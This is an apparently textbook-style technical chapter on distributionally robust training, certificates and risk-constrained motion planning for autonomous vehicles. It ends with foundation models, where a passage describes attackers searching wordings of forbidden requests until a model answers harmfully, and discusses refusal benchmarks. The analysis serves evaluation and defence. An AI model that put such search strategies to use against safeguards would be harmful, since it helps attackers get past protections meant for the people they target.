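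Misses can also cluster even when the long-run average is correct. A system that gave unlimited ranges for 95% of its predictions and empty ones for the rest would meet a 95% coverage target on average but be useless in practice. For an emergency brake, engineers can start with a robust set and use recalibration only to widen it. The robust set then keeps its coverage on the first frames after any shift within its ball, while recalibration responds to persistent shifts outside the ball.

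## Training and certifying networks against distribution shift

The methods so far take the network as given and bound how badly it can do. Engineers can also train a network to lose less performance under shift, by minimising the worst average loss over an ambiguity set:

minimise over θ: max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss on an input x, which keeps its correct answer when it moves.

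### Ordinary, adversarial and distributional training

Distributionally robust training with a radius of zero is ordinary training on the average loss. A W∞ ball of radius r allows every training image to change by up to r, so the network trains on the worst version of each image. This is adversarial training, the usual defence against attackers who make small changes to an image to cause an error. A W₁ or W₂ ball limits only the average change, so a few images may change a lot.

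Suppose the distance estimator's errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and that each percentage point of extra brightness raises the estimate by 0.15 m and each point less lowers it by the same amount. The table gives the worst root-mean-square error for a radius of one point.

| Set | Worst root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Radius zero | 0.50 m |
| W∞ ball | 0.63 m |
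| W₂ ball | 0.65 m |
| W₁ ball | no limit |

The W₁ ball puts no limit on the worst-case squared error, because squared error grows faster than the distance moved. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) proves the general rule for linear models whose inputs can move any distance. If the loss grows as a power of the error, and that power is higher than the order of the ball, the worst-case loss is infinite.

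For the W₂ ball, the worst error is the original 0.50 m plus the sensitivity times the radius. Suppose a second network has an original error of 0.52 m but a sensitivity of only 0.05 m per point. Ordinary training would select the first network because its original error is lower, but at a radius of one point the second has a worst error of 0.57 m, compared with 0.65 m for the first. The second network has the lower worst error at any radius above 0.2 points.

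### Putting a price on movement

For a deep network, finding the worst distribution in a ball is usually intractable. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the limit on movement with a price γ per unit of squared distance. Each input then has its own penalised worst loss:

φ(x) = max over x′ of { ℓ(θ, x′) − γ · d(x, x′)² }

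By this definition, moving an input from x to x′ gives a loss of at most φ(x) + γ · d(x, x′)². Averaging over any transport plan whose mean squared distance is at most r² gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[φ] + γ · r²

This holds for every γ, and the best γ gives the exact worst case over the W₂ ball. In the brightness example, the best γ for a radius of one point is 0.0975. The average of φ is then 0.325, and adding γ · r² = 0.0975 gives 0.4225, the square of 0.65. The worst distribution changes brightness by two points per metre of error, so it shifts a frame with a 0.5 m error by one point and a frame with a 1.5 m error by three.

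Sinha and colleagues fix γ and minimise the average of φ, which leads to a simple training loop:

1. Draw a training input x.
2. Starting from x, take gradient steps that increase the loss minus the price of moving. The experiments used 15 steps.
3. Update the weights using the gradient of the loss at the new input x′.
4. Repeat with another input.

The loop takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

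### What the certificate covers

The right-hand side of the inequality is a certificate, a computed upper bound on the average loss for every distribution in the set. The bound is guaranteed only if the second step of the loop finds the true maximum. If the search stops at a lower local maximum, the computed φ is too small and the average loss may exceed the bound.

Sinha and colleagues therefore require a smooth loss, whose gradient with respect to the input has a finite Lipschitz constant. If γ is at least as large as that constant, the penalty for moving the input outweighs the upward curvature of the loss, and gradient steps lead to the maximum. Networks with ReLU activations have kinks, and finding their worst inputs is NP-hard, so they used a smooth alternative called ELU.

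The smoothness condition also explains why the method covers only moderate shifts. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ times the distance moved, so a large penalty γ keeps every input close to where it started. A smaller γ allows larger shifts but loses the guarantee. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the condition held for 98% of training images at the main setting of γ, but failed for more than 10% of them at half that value.

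In the MNIST tests, all the networks kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. The penalised network resisted small attacks at least as well as networks from other adversarial training methods, but did worse against large ones.

The certificate must also allow for sampling error. The general allowance covers every network that training could have produced. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for practical use, and their plots leave it out. Engineers can use a smaller one if they fix the network and γ before averaging φ over fresh test inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality then gives an allowance of 0.012 at 95% confidence.

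Even an exact certificate for the average loss may give only a loose bound on the failure rate. Every frame with an error of 2 m or more has a squared error of at least 4 m². In the brightness example, the worst-case average squared error of 0.4225 m² therefore shows only that the failure rate is at most 10.6%, far above the 1% in the estimator's contract.

### Estimating the worst case from gradients

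A fixed price corresponds to some radius, but engineers cannot choose that radius in advance. Later work started from the radius and used a first-order approximation instead. For a small W₂ ball,

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + r · √( E[‖∇ℓ‖²] )

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a W∞ ball, the average gradient norm replaces the root-mean-square.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) turned this approximation into an attack that changes some images more than others. It tested image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When every pixel of every image could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the classifiers' average accuracy was 57.66%. When the attack was instead limited to a W₂ ball of the same radius, average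 accuracy fell to 45.46%. The W₂ attack does more damage because it leaves images that the network already gets wrong unchanged, and it can make smaller changes to images that are easy to misclassify so that it can make larger changes to those that need them.

The same work estimates the share of its accuracy that a network keeps:

share kept ≥ (loss on misclassified images − worst-case loss) / (loss on misclassified images − average loss)

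If a network's loss averages 0.5 overall and 2.0 on misclassified images, and its worst-case loss is 0.8, the network keeps about 80% of its accuracy. For one common architecture, the estimate took about half a second per 100 images, while a standard set of attacks took about 400 seconds.

However, the estimate is reliable only for small radii. At a radius of 8/255, some of the supposed lower bounds were higher than the accuracy that remained under attack. In the brightness example, the first-order formula similarly underestimates the worst-case loss, giving 0.40 m² instead of 0.4225 m². Engineers can use such estimates to compare networks quickly, but not to guarantee a maximum loss.

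### Fine-tuning against distributional attacks

Bai, He and colleagues (2025) used the W₂ attack for training in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They took five RobustBench networks that already resisted W∞ attacks and trained them for up to 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. The training loss combined the error on clean images with a penalty for changing the output under attack. The table shows accuracy before and after this training, with a radius of 8/255 for both attacks.

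| Earlier training data | Clean images | W∞ attack | W₂ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 2019 network | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 only, 2024 network | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra images from another dataset | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
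| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Accuracy under the W₂ attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. For the network trained with extra images from another dataset, the loss was three times the gain. The three networks with extra training data also became less robust to the W∞ attack. Bai and colleagues suggest that training from scratch against both attacks might avoid this, but would take much more computation.

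These are the best results from eight training settings per network, and one setting reduced a network's clean accuracy from 92.16% to 57.68%. The evaluation also used nearly the same attack as training, so a stronger attack might remove part of the gain.

### Certificates from 2026

Chu proves an upper bound that can be tighter than the Lipschitz bound. Let Δ(t) be the most that the loss of any data point can rise if the point moves by at most t, and let C be the smallest concave function that is never below Δ. If a shift moves the data by at most r on average, the average loss rises by at most C(r). The proof uses the fact that the average of a concave function is never higher than the function's value at the average.

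The concave certificate is tighter than the Lipschitz bound when the loss levels off for large movements. A single tanh neuron, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, can change by at most 1.93 when its input changes by 4, while the Lipschitz bound allows 4. The advantage shrinks in wider layers, and ReLU layers have no advantage at all. Chu's formula gives 3.70 for a layer of 16 tanh neurons and almost exactly 4 for a layer of 1,000.

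Chu computed the certificate for a network with two layers of 16 tanh neurons, which predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid from two coordinates. The certificate was tighter than the Lipschitz bound throughout training. But for a pass/fail loss it can be useless, because Δ depends on the single most vulnerable data point. If one of the estimator's passing frames has a margin of 2.5 mm, a W₁ radius of 2.5 mm gives a bound of 100%, whereas the exact worst case in the earlier example was 1.30%.

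Gokavarapu and colleagues keep the Lipschitz bound and propose getting the network's Lipschitz constant from a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output. Their paper gives worked examples but no results for trained networks.

Its bound also needs a stronger assumption than the stated one, covariate shift. Suppose an estimator always outputs 30 m, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. If every car is 30 m away in the test and 40 m away in deployment, the average error rises from 0 to 10 m. This is covariate shift, because the relation between image and correct distance has not changed, but the bound allows no increase in error. The bound does hold if the shift changes each image without changing its correct answer, as when a lens gets slightly dirty.

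The PAC-Bayes bound by Herceg and Antunes for randomly chosen controllers adds two terms to the average training loss: L · r, where L is the controller's Lipschitz constant, and an allowance for finite data. The engineers fix one distribution over controllers before seeing the data and may choose another afterwards. For n samples and confidence 1 − β, the allowance is

√( 2σ² · (KL + ln(n / β)) / (n − 1) )

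σ measures how widely the loss varies between samples, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over controllers. Because L differs between controllers, training can favour those that react less to a change in disturbances. An earlier PAC-Bayes bound for distribution shift added the same constant for every controller, so that term did not affect which controllers training favoured.

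With a KL of 5 and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.17σ for 1,000 samples and 0.02σ for 100,000. A distribution over the weights of a large network could have a much larger KL. With a KL of 10,000, the term would be 1.4σ even with 10,000 samples. Herceg and Antunes work out L and σ for linear systems, where both follow from how strongly disturbances affect the controlled system.

| Certificate | Guaranteed upper bound? | Scale shown |
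|---|---|---|
| Penalised loss | Yes, if the search finds the true maximum | Small convolutional network on MNIST |
| First-order estimate | No | Large image classifiers on CIFAR-10 |
| Concave certificate | Yes | Two layers of 16 neurons |
| Verified Lipschitz bound | Yes, if inputs keep their correct answers | Worked examples only |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Yes, with stated confidence and on average over controllers | Linear controllers |

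Only one method in the table has results for large image networks, and it gives no guarantee. For a camera network, engineers would do better to freeze the trained network and use the buffer method described earlier on fresh test data.

### Weather and new cities

Natural shifts usually change images far more than these methods allow. A pixel change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. Light fog that blends every pixel 20% of the way towards light grey can change a black pixel by 16% of that range. A W∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes such fog, and a W₂ ball of the same radius allows it in at most 3.8% of frames. In a new city, each frame shows a different street, so some pixels change from nearly black to nearly white. The W₂ ball allows that in about 0.1% of frames.

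A network can perform well outside the ball it trained on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simulated cart that balances a pole, in episodes of at most 400 steps. They trained one controller normally and one with penalised changes to the pole's state, then altered the physics.

| Change | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 399.7 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 steps | 334.0 steps |
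| Pole half as long | 245.2 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 steps | 398.5 steps |

Robust training helped greatly, although nobody had designed these changes as attacks. But the controller was a lookup table with 450 states, not a neural network that processes images. Bai and colleagues also cite 2018 work that used Wasserstein training to improve networks' performance on unseen data distributions.

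Other results suggest that robust training could fail to help, or could do harm. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, three networks became more robust to one kind of small pixel change and less robust to another, so robustness to small pixel changes doesn't guarantee robustness to fog. In the tabular tasks that Gardner and colleagues studied, accuracy before a shift helped explain accuracy after it. If camera networks follow the same pattern, a network that loses 3 points of clean accuracy to robust training may also do worse in a new city.

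None of these experiments used real weather or a move between cities, so engineers have to test the penalty's effect on their own data. They could train an ordinary network without the penalty and a robust one with it, both on day and night frames, and compare them on the 500 rainy frames. Suppose the ordinary network fails on 16 frames and the robust one on 8. If those 8 are among the 16, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two networks fail on entirely different frames, the same difference would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and the engineers would need more rain data.

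## Motion planning with distributionally robust chance constraints

A motion planner searches for the cheapest path, for example in time or energy, whose collision probability stays within a risk level ε. In the distributionally robust version, this limit has to hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set:

minimise over paths x: cost(x), subject to Pr_Q(collision on x) ≤ ε for every Q with W₁(P̂, Q) ≤ r

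Here P̂ is the distribution of the recorded data and r is the radius. Checking a single path requires only the earlier calculation that moves the data points nearest to failure. Searching for a path is harder because the data points near a collision change with the path.

### A planning loop for a crossing

Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian at the side of the road, and a neural network predicts where the pedestrian will be two seconds later. The planning loop has five steps:

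1. Run the network on recorded encounters that played no part in its training. For each one, record how much closer to the car's path the pedestrian came than the network predicted.
2. Put a Wasserstein ball around these errors, with a radius that covers sampling error and shift.
3. Calculate how much clearance the car must keep from the predicted position.
4. Find the cheapest path that keeps this clearance.
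5. Drive the first part of the path, observe the pedestrian again and return to step 4.

If the same errors apply to every path, the engineers can do the first three steps before the car drives. A real planner needs a separate list of errors for each look-ahead time, but one list is enough to show the effect of the radius.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 errors from separate encounters and permit a 1% risk. The ten largest errors are 2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 m. Each error leaves a margin equal to the clearance minus the error, or zero if the pedestrian reaches the car. The risk stays within 1% for every distribution in the ball if the ten smallest margins add up to at least 1,000 × r, where r is the ball's radius. At a clearance of 1.1 m, six of these margins are zero and the other four are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m. They add up to 1 m, which is just enough for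 a radius of 1 mm.

| Radius | Exact clearance | Clearance with the conditional value-at-risk approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 m | 1.20 m |
| 1 mm | 1.10 m | 1.30 m |
| 2 mm | 1.28 m | 1.40 m |
| 5 mm | 1.67 m | 1.70 m |
| 8 mm | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 13 mm | 2.50 m | 2.50 m |
| 15 mm | 2.70 m | 2.70 m |

If the road allows at most 2.5 m of clearance, no path past the pedestrian remains once the radius exceeds 13 mm. Above 8 mm, each extra millimetre of radius adds 10 cm of clearance, because the worst case concentrates the whole average shift on 1% of encounters. At a risk level of 0.1%, each millimetre would add 1 m.

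A radius of 13 mm is too small even to cover sampling error. If all errors lie between −5 and +5 m, the radius guaranteed to cover sampling error with 95% confidence is about 55 cm for 1,000 encounters. Reducing it to 13 mm would take about 1.8 million encounters.

A conformal prediction set needs far less data. If 0.5% of errors may change arbitrarily and the rest may grow by up to 0.2 m, the engineers take the 996th smallest error, 1.2 m, and add 0.2 m. The resulting clearance of 1.4 m keeps the risk within 1% on average over calibration sets. But this is practical only if the predictor is accurate, because the 30 m circles from the earlier nuScenes test are too large for any street.

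### Solving for the path

In the crossing example, the planner only has to choose one clearance, so sorting the errors is enough. With many path variables, the planner can use the exact form from *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*. Let mᵢ(x) be the margin by which path x avoids a collision in recorded case i, with a negative value for a collision. The path satisfies the robust constraint if there are numbers t, sᵢ ≥ 0 and qᵢ ∈ {0, 1} such that

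ε · N · t − Σ sᵢ ≥ r · N

mᵢ(x) + M · qᵢ ≥ t − sᵢ for every i

M · (1 − qᵢ) ≥ t − sᵢ for every i

where M is a large constant. Setting qᵢ to 1 writes off case i as a collision with a margin of zero, and setting it to 0 uses the actual margin. The number t is a cut-off, and sᵢ is the amount by which case i falls short of it. At the best choice of t, the left side of the first line is the sum of the εN smallest margins.

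This is a mixed-integer program if the margins and the objective are linear in the path variables. When several conditions must all hold, such as staying left of one pedestrian and right of another, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins. The planner can choose which side to pass a pedestrian on by solving the problem once for each side and keeping the path with the lower objective value.

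Each recorded case adds a yes/no variable, and the problem is NP-hard. Tests of the exact method involved planning deliveries from 5 factories to as many as 50 distribution centres, with a risk level of 10%. The table gives median solution times for 50 centres.

| Samples | No ambiguity set | Radius of 0.001 | Larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 s | 167 s | 0.2–0.3 s |
| 100 | 1,293 s | over an hour | 5–20 s |
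| 150 | over an hour | over an hour | 189–325 s |

Larger radii make the problem easier to solve because they leave fewer ways to choose which samples may violate the constraint. But even a 5-second solve time is too long for a planner that updates its path ten times a second, and 100 samples are too few for a low risk level.

The usual shortcut is to limit the conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst ε share of cases, instead of the probability. According to *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, the only difference from the exact condition is that a recorded collision counts as a negative margin instead of zero. For the crossing, the required clearance becomes the average of the ten largest errors plus r / ε:

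c ≥ 1.2 m + 100 · r

The approximation is exact when no recorded case is a collision on the chosen path, which is why the two columns in the clearance table agree from 8 mm. It also makes the problem convex and therefore much faster to solve. However, the approximation is sensitive to outliers. If a tracking fault turned the largest error from 2 m into 20 m, the average of the worst ten would rise to 3 m and no path would qualify at any radius. Under the exact condition, the largest possible radius would fall only from 13 to 12.5 mm.

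Jiang and Xie (2023), in *ALSO-X#*, use the conditional value-at-risk to find candidates but check them against the actual chance constraint:

1. Set a cost budget halfway between a lower and an upper limit on the cost.
2. Among the paths within this budget, find the one with the lowest conditional value-at-risk loss.
3. Check whether this path satisfies the robust chance constraint.
4. If it does, make the budget the new upper limit. If not, make it the new lower limit. Repeat until the limits nearly meet.

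The published pseudocode swaps the two updates in step 4, but the accompanying text gives them correctly. In the crossing example, a larger budget always increases the clearance, so the method finds the exact answer.

Jiang and Xie prove that their method never gives a worse solution than the conditional value-at-risk approximation. In tests with a W₂ ball and continuous variables, the method improved the objective by 5–11%. With 1,000 samples and 100 variables, it took about 14 seconds, while the approximation took under 2.

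They also compared it with an exact solver on a wireless network problem with 56 or 72 samples. On average, their method took 21–42 seconds and found solutions 0.1–0.4% better than the solver's best after 60 seconds. None of these tests involved a moving vehicle.

### Ambiguity tubes

Gracia and colleagues plan paths around fixed obstacles for a vehicle that unknown disturbances push off course. The vehicle's dynamics must be linear, or a feedback controller must be able to make them behave linearly. The controller steers the vehicle back towards its planned path, and its deviations from that path then have the same distribution for every path. The planner can therefore learn this distribution once and shift it along any candidate path.

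Gracia and colleagues learn an ambiguity tube, a sequence of Wasserstein balls, one for each time step. With 99.9% confidence, every ball contains the true distribution at its time step. They build the balls for 20 time steps from data and derive the rest from the vehicle's equations. The tube covers all future time steps because a stable controller makes the distribution converge.

The vehicle in the main experiment has four state variables, but the obstacles restrict only its position. Gracia and colleagues therefore learn a two-dimensional tube, which needs much less data than a four-dimensional one. They still use 100 million sampled trajectories, which would take about 32 years to collect on a real robot at ten seconds each.

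The planner grows a tree of random movements and keeps a new position only if it passes a safety check. The permitted collision probability appears to be 1%, although the paper prints 0.01 as the required probability of safety. One check is slow because it calculates the exact worst case over the distributions in the ball. A faster check draws a circle that contains enough probability under every one of those distributions and rejects the position if the circle touches an obstacle. An adaptive version starts with the faster check and learns when a rejected position is worth checking exactly.

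Two of the planners compared use mean-and-covariance sets. One splits the permitted risk equally among obstacles, and the other splits it according to how dangerous each obstacle is. The table shows how often each planner found a path within 300 seconds, over 100 runs per setting.

| Noise and scene | Moment-based planners | Quick check | Exact check | Adaptive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, random obstacles | 13% and 25% | 75% | 34% | 81% |
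| Gaussian, passage 0.5 wide | 100% and 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Gaussian, passage 0.3 wide | 0% and 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Gaussian, passage 0.18 wide | 0% and 0% | 0% | 81% | 97% |
| Non-Gaussian, random obstacles | 3% and 9% | 60% | 27% | 76% |
| Non-Gaussian, passage 0.5 wide | 0% and 0% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Non-Gaussian, passage 0.3 wide | 0% and 0% | 0% | 71% | 33% |

The moment-based planners fail in narrow passages because a mean-and-covariance set requires a clearance of about ten standard deviations at a 1% risk. The non-Gaussian noise in the experiment is usually close to its maximum size, so its standard deviation is large relative to that maximum. For a single disturbance, ten standard deviations are nearly six times the largest possible value. However, the planners being compared do not have equal information, since the moment-based ones receive only a mean and a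 covariance.

The success rates depend on computing speed as well as conservatism. In the 0.3-wide passage with Gaussian noise, the adaptive check took 24 seconds on average and the quick check 0.3 seconds. With non-Gaussian noise, the adaptive check found a path less than half as often as the exact check. In open scenes, one moment-based planner took 0.01–0.02 seconds, while the adaptive check took 4.5 seconds or more.

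In simulations of the chosen paths, 99–100% of trials succeeded. Gracia and colleagues also tested a simulated drone with eight state variables, using one two-dimensional tube for its position and another for its control commands. The planner found a path in every run, taking 4–10 seconds on average.

The tube covers only sampling error. To also cover distribution shift, engineers would have to enlarge every ball, and the narrowest passages would probably become impassable first. The experiments include no moving obstacles or learned predictor, so they do not show how the planner would perform at a crossing.

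### Nonlinear vehicles

For a nonlinear vehicle, the deviations depend on the path, so a single tube can't be used for all paths. *Learn-To-Propagate*, from November 2026, instead uses the Lipschitz rule to calculate a new ball after every movement, but this can soon make the radius too large. The planner then picks a promising position, simulates the movements that lead there with fresh noise samples, learns a smaller ball from the results, and grows another tree from that position.

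One of the five simulated tests uses a truck with a trailer, whose equations include a neural network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.21. Over 90 steps, this constant alone would multiply the radius by about 28 million. The planner learned a new ball about every nine steps, over which the radius grows less than sixfold.

| Simulated system | Success with new balls | Average time | Success of the sampling planner |
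|---|---|---|---|
| Switched system | 100% | 0.08 s | 0% |
| Car in a maze | 100% | 1.6 s | 85% |
| Unicycle in a maze | 100% | 2.2 s | 80% |
| Truck with trailer | 100% | 56 s | 0% |
| Six-dimensional point mass | 100% | 1.3 s | 100% |

Each success rate comes from 20 runs. Without new balls, the method failed in every run. The sampling planner encloses 1,000 simulated positions in a padded shape and keeps that shape away from obstacles. It exceeded its two-minute time limit in all 20 truck runs. Its practical version has no stated confidence level, whereas the new method's guarantee holds with 99.99% confidence.

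That guarantee assumes the equations are correct and that noise at different steps is independent. The neural network in the truck test is part of the assumed equations, so the guarantee does not cover the difference between the network and a real truck. The method also needs many noise samples and a reasonably tight Lipschitz constant.

### When people react to the vehicle

Both of these planners avoid obstacles whose motion does not depend on the vehicle, but a pedestrian may step forward because a car slows down. The recorded prediction errors then reflect how people behaved around the cars that collected the data, so a planner that drives differently changes the error distribution.

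Suppose the new planner yields more often, and 4% of the pedestrians who used to wait now step 1.5 m into the road. The errors then shift by 6 cm on average, far more than the 13 mm that the crossing can tolerate. A more cautious planner could make the problem worse, because people may learn that the car always stops.

The ambiguity set can depend on the planned path. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (Rahaman, Kumari and Hota, 2025) predicts another vehicle's position from the car's own planned motion. It puts a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) ball around the prediction, so the centre of the ball moves when the planner changes the path. The constraint limits the conditional value-at-risk for every distribution in the ball.

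In the simulations, the car approaches a slower vehicle in the same lane. The training data come from a vehicle that tries to avoid collisions. In the tests, the other vehicle either does the same, ignores the car, or behaves adversarially, changing its speed by twice as much as the car does. Over 25 runs per setting, a planner that assumed constant speed kept a minimum distance close to the safety limit and collided in some of the examples shown. Using the car's planned motion to predict the other vehicle's motion increased the minimum distance slightly. Adding the ambiguity set increased it further, and a larger radius for the set increased both the distance and the computation time.

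Rahaman and colleagues also measured the shift between behaviours. The MMD was below 0.001 between runs with the same behaviour, 0.62 between cooperative and neutral vehicles, and 1.67 between cooperative and adversarial ones. With a standard Gaussian kernel, the MMD cannot exceed 1.41, so these are probably squared values. If so, the largest corresponds to an MMD of 1.29, and a ball of that radius excludes very little.

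The experiment supports the idea of a path-dependent set but does not provide a guarantee, because the optimisation enforces its condition only at the recorded positions. Each predictor in the tests used eight of them. Conditioning on the car's motion also leaves less data for each case. If the engineers sorted their 1,000 encounters into five styles of approach, each style would have 200, too few to show a risk below 1% even with no failures.

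Another response is to collect new errors while the new planner drives, with a safety driver on board, and to repeat this whenever the planner changes. If each more cautious version makes people bolder, the required clearance may keep growing. The engineers would then have to find a driving style at which the clearance stops growing before claiming any risk level.

### From one time step to a whole journey

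Gracia and colleagues, *Learn-To-Propagate* and Rahaman and colleagues limit the risk separately at each time step. A limit of 1% per step over 40 steps allows a collision probability of up to 40% for the journey, or up to 33% if collisions at different steps are independent. The ambiguity tube's 99.9% confidence applies to all steps at once, but it is confidence that the balls contain the true distributions, not that the vehicle arrives safely.

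The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. Suppose the car needs ten time steps to pass the pedestrian, with the same list of errors at each step. A total risk of 1% leaves 0.1% per step, so the required clearance becomes 2.0 m + 1,000 · r. The largest radius that fits within 2.5 m then falls from 13 mm to 0.5 mm.

Treating each encounter as a single case is usually less conservative. The engineers record the largest of the encounter's ten errors and apply the 1% limit to these largest errors. If an error usually persists from one step to the next, the largest errors are not much larger than the errors at a single step.

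Even a limit per encounter may be far too weak. If the car passed 20 pedestrians a day with an independent 1% risk each time, it would have an 18% chance of at least one collision each day. A limit of one collision in a million encounters would leave no useful Wasserstein radius at this crossing, because each micrometre of radius would add a metre of clearance. The car would then need a different safeguard, such as driving slowly enough to stop after the pedestrian moves.

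### When no path qualifies

The planner needs a fallback ready in case it fails to find a new path. A common design accepts a path only if it ends in a safe stop, so if the next search fails, the car follows the rest of the last accepted path. A car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 9 m to stop, plus 4 m for a half-second delay. It should therefore start braking 13 m before the crossing unless it already has a path that qualifies.

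The planning horizon also has to be long enough to cover a full stop. Rahaman and colleagues' planner looks 0.8 seconds ahead, but their simulated car needs 3.75 seconds to stop from its target speed of 15 m/s. The car could follow an acceptable path into a situation where no acceptable path remains. They suggest a fast safety filter that adjusts the commands between planning updates, which can prevent some collisions but can't shorten the braking distance.

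Stopping can be dangerous too, for example on a railway crossing or in front of a fast truck. Engineers have to include the stop in the risk calculation and decide where the car must not stop. The planner should let the car enter such a place only once it has a path all the way across.

A search can fail even when a path exists. The tree planners may have run out of time, or the conditional value-at-risk approximation may have rejected a path that satisfies the exact constraint. If time allows, the car can slow down and search again with newer observations and a shorter prediction. The pedestrian may also have crossed by then.

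If every path exceeds the risk level, the planner should not reduce the ambiguity set's radius to make one feasible, because doing so does not make the shift any smaller. It can choose the path with the lowest worst-case collision probability, but it should record that the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers can then count how often this happens. If it happens frequently at one crossing, the car needs a better predictor there, or the crossing should be excluded from its operational design domain.

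## Foundation models and open-ended inputs

A motion planner receives a fixed list of quantities, such as positions and speeds. A foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for many uses, accepts almost any text, and a vision-language model accepts images as well. Developers can still measure a failure rate on test prompts, but they have much less control over how much real prompts will differ from those in the test.

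Users choose what to ask a foundation model, and some of them search for failures. A change in the weather, by contrast, isn't chosen to make a distance estimator fail. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the possible wordings of a forbidden request, and an attacker tries wordings at random. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who finds a wording that always produces a harmful answer can send it every time, which makes the failure rate for that user 100%.

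The model also influences its own inputs. A user's second question depends on the first answer. An agent, which uses a model to take actions such as running programs, reads the results of its earlier actions. Conversations recorded with an old version therefore do not show what people will write to a new one. People also find new uses for the model after the test and connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested.

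### Why a radius has no basis here

An ambiguity set needs a centre that represents some real use and a radius large enough to cover the shift from that use to deployment. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that the first problem is justifying the centre. Anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible inputs to a language model, but defining one is no evidence that future conversations will follow it. Past conversations alone cannot identify the process that generates inputs, which depends on users' choices, the model's responses, the interface and the workflow. Without a justified link between test and use, an average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) cannot guarantee performance in use.

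The same objection applies to the radius, because someone who cannot say which process produces the inputs has no grounds for saying how far that process can shift.

How well a medical chatbot works depends partly on its users. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those using a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users gave the models incomplete information, a problem that a test with complete case descriptions would not reveal.

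A provider can use logs of real conversations to measure how much they change from week to week, which is a reasonable basis for predicting the average behaviour of ordinary traffic. But the rule for past shifts requires the next shift to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, and a product launch or a newly published attack breaks that condition. The average failure rate over all traffic can also be low even when every prompt from one attacker succeeds.

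The argument does not rule out guarantees that hold for every input and so require no assumption about the input distribution. For example, a program without permission to send payments cannot send one, whatever the user types.

### From a classifier score to total variation

Benchmarks of harmful requests give a numerical test of how large a generic ball would have to be. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three language models to refuse such requests and tested them on three benchmarks. To check that the benchmarks differed from the training prompts, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and reported its AUC, the probability that it gives a random benchmark prompt a higher score than a random training prompt.

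An AUC implies a minimum total variation t. For any threshold, let u be the share of training prompts that score above it and v the share of benchmark prompts that do. Scoring above the threshold is an event, so v can exceed u by at most t, and v cannot exceed 1. The AUC is the area under the curve of v against u, which gives

AUC ≤ ∫ from 0 to 1 of min(1, u + t) du = 1 − (1 − t)² / 2

Solving for t gives

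t ≥ 1 − √( 2(1 − AUC) )

The classifier sees only a numerical summary of each prompt. Since summarising cannot increase total variation, the limit also holds for the prompts themselves.

| Compared with the training prompts | AUC | Minimum total variation | Harmful answers after standard training, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.94 | 2.1% to 45.9% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 0.79 | 17.8% to 35.2% |
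| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 0.73 | 10.9% to 33.3% |
| Random split of the training prompts | 0.503 | 0.003 | not tested |

These values ignore sampling error, which matters little here. If the AUC for HEx-PHI were one standard deviation lower, at 0.949, the total variation would still be at least 0.68.

The radius adds directly to the failure probability, so even a model that never failed on the training prompts would have a worst-case failure probability of at least 73% over a ball containing HEx-PHI, and at least 94% over one containing AdvBench. Neither figure is useful for assessing the model. One model gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of AdvBench prompts, even though AdvBench is furthest from the training prompts.

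However, the comparison uses benchmarks, not deployment data. If 5% of real prompts resembled HEx-PHI and the rest resembled the training prompts, the total variation distance would be at most 0.05, and the failure rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points. The provider would need evidence for the 5%, and the limit would apply only to the average failure rate over all users.

### Grouping prompts by topic

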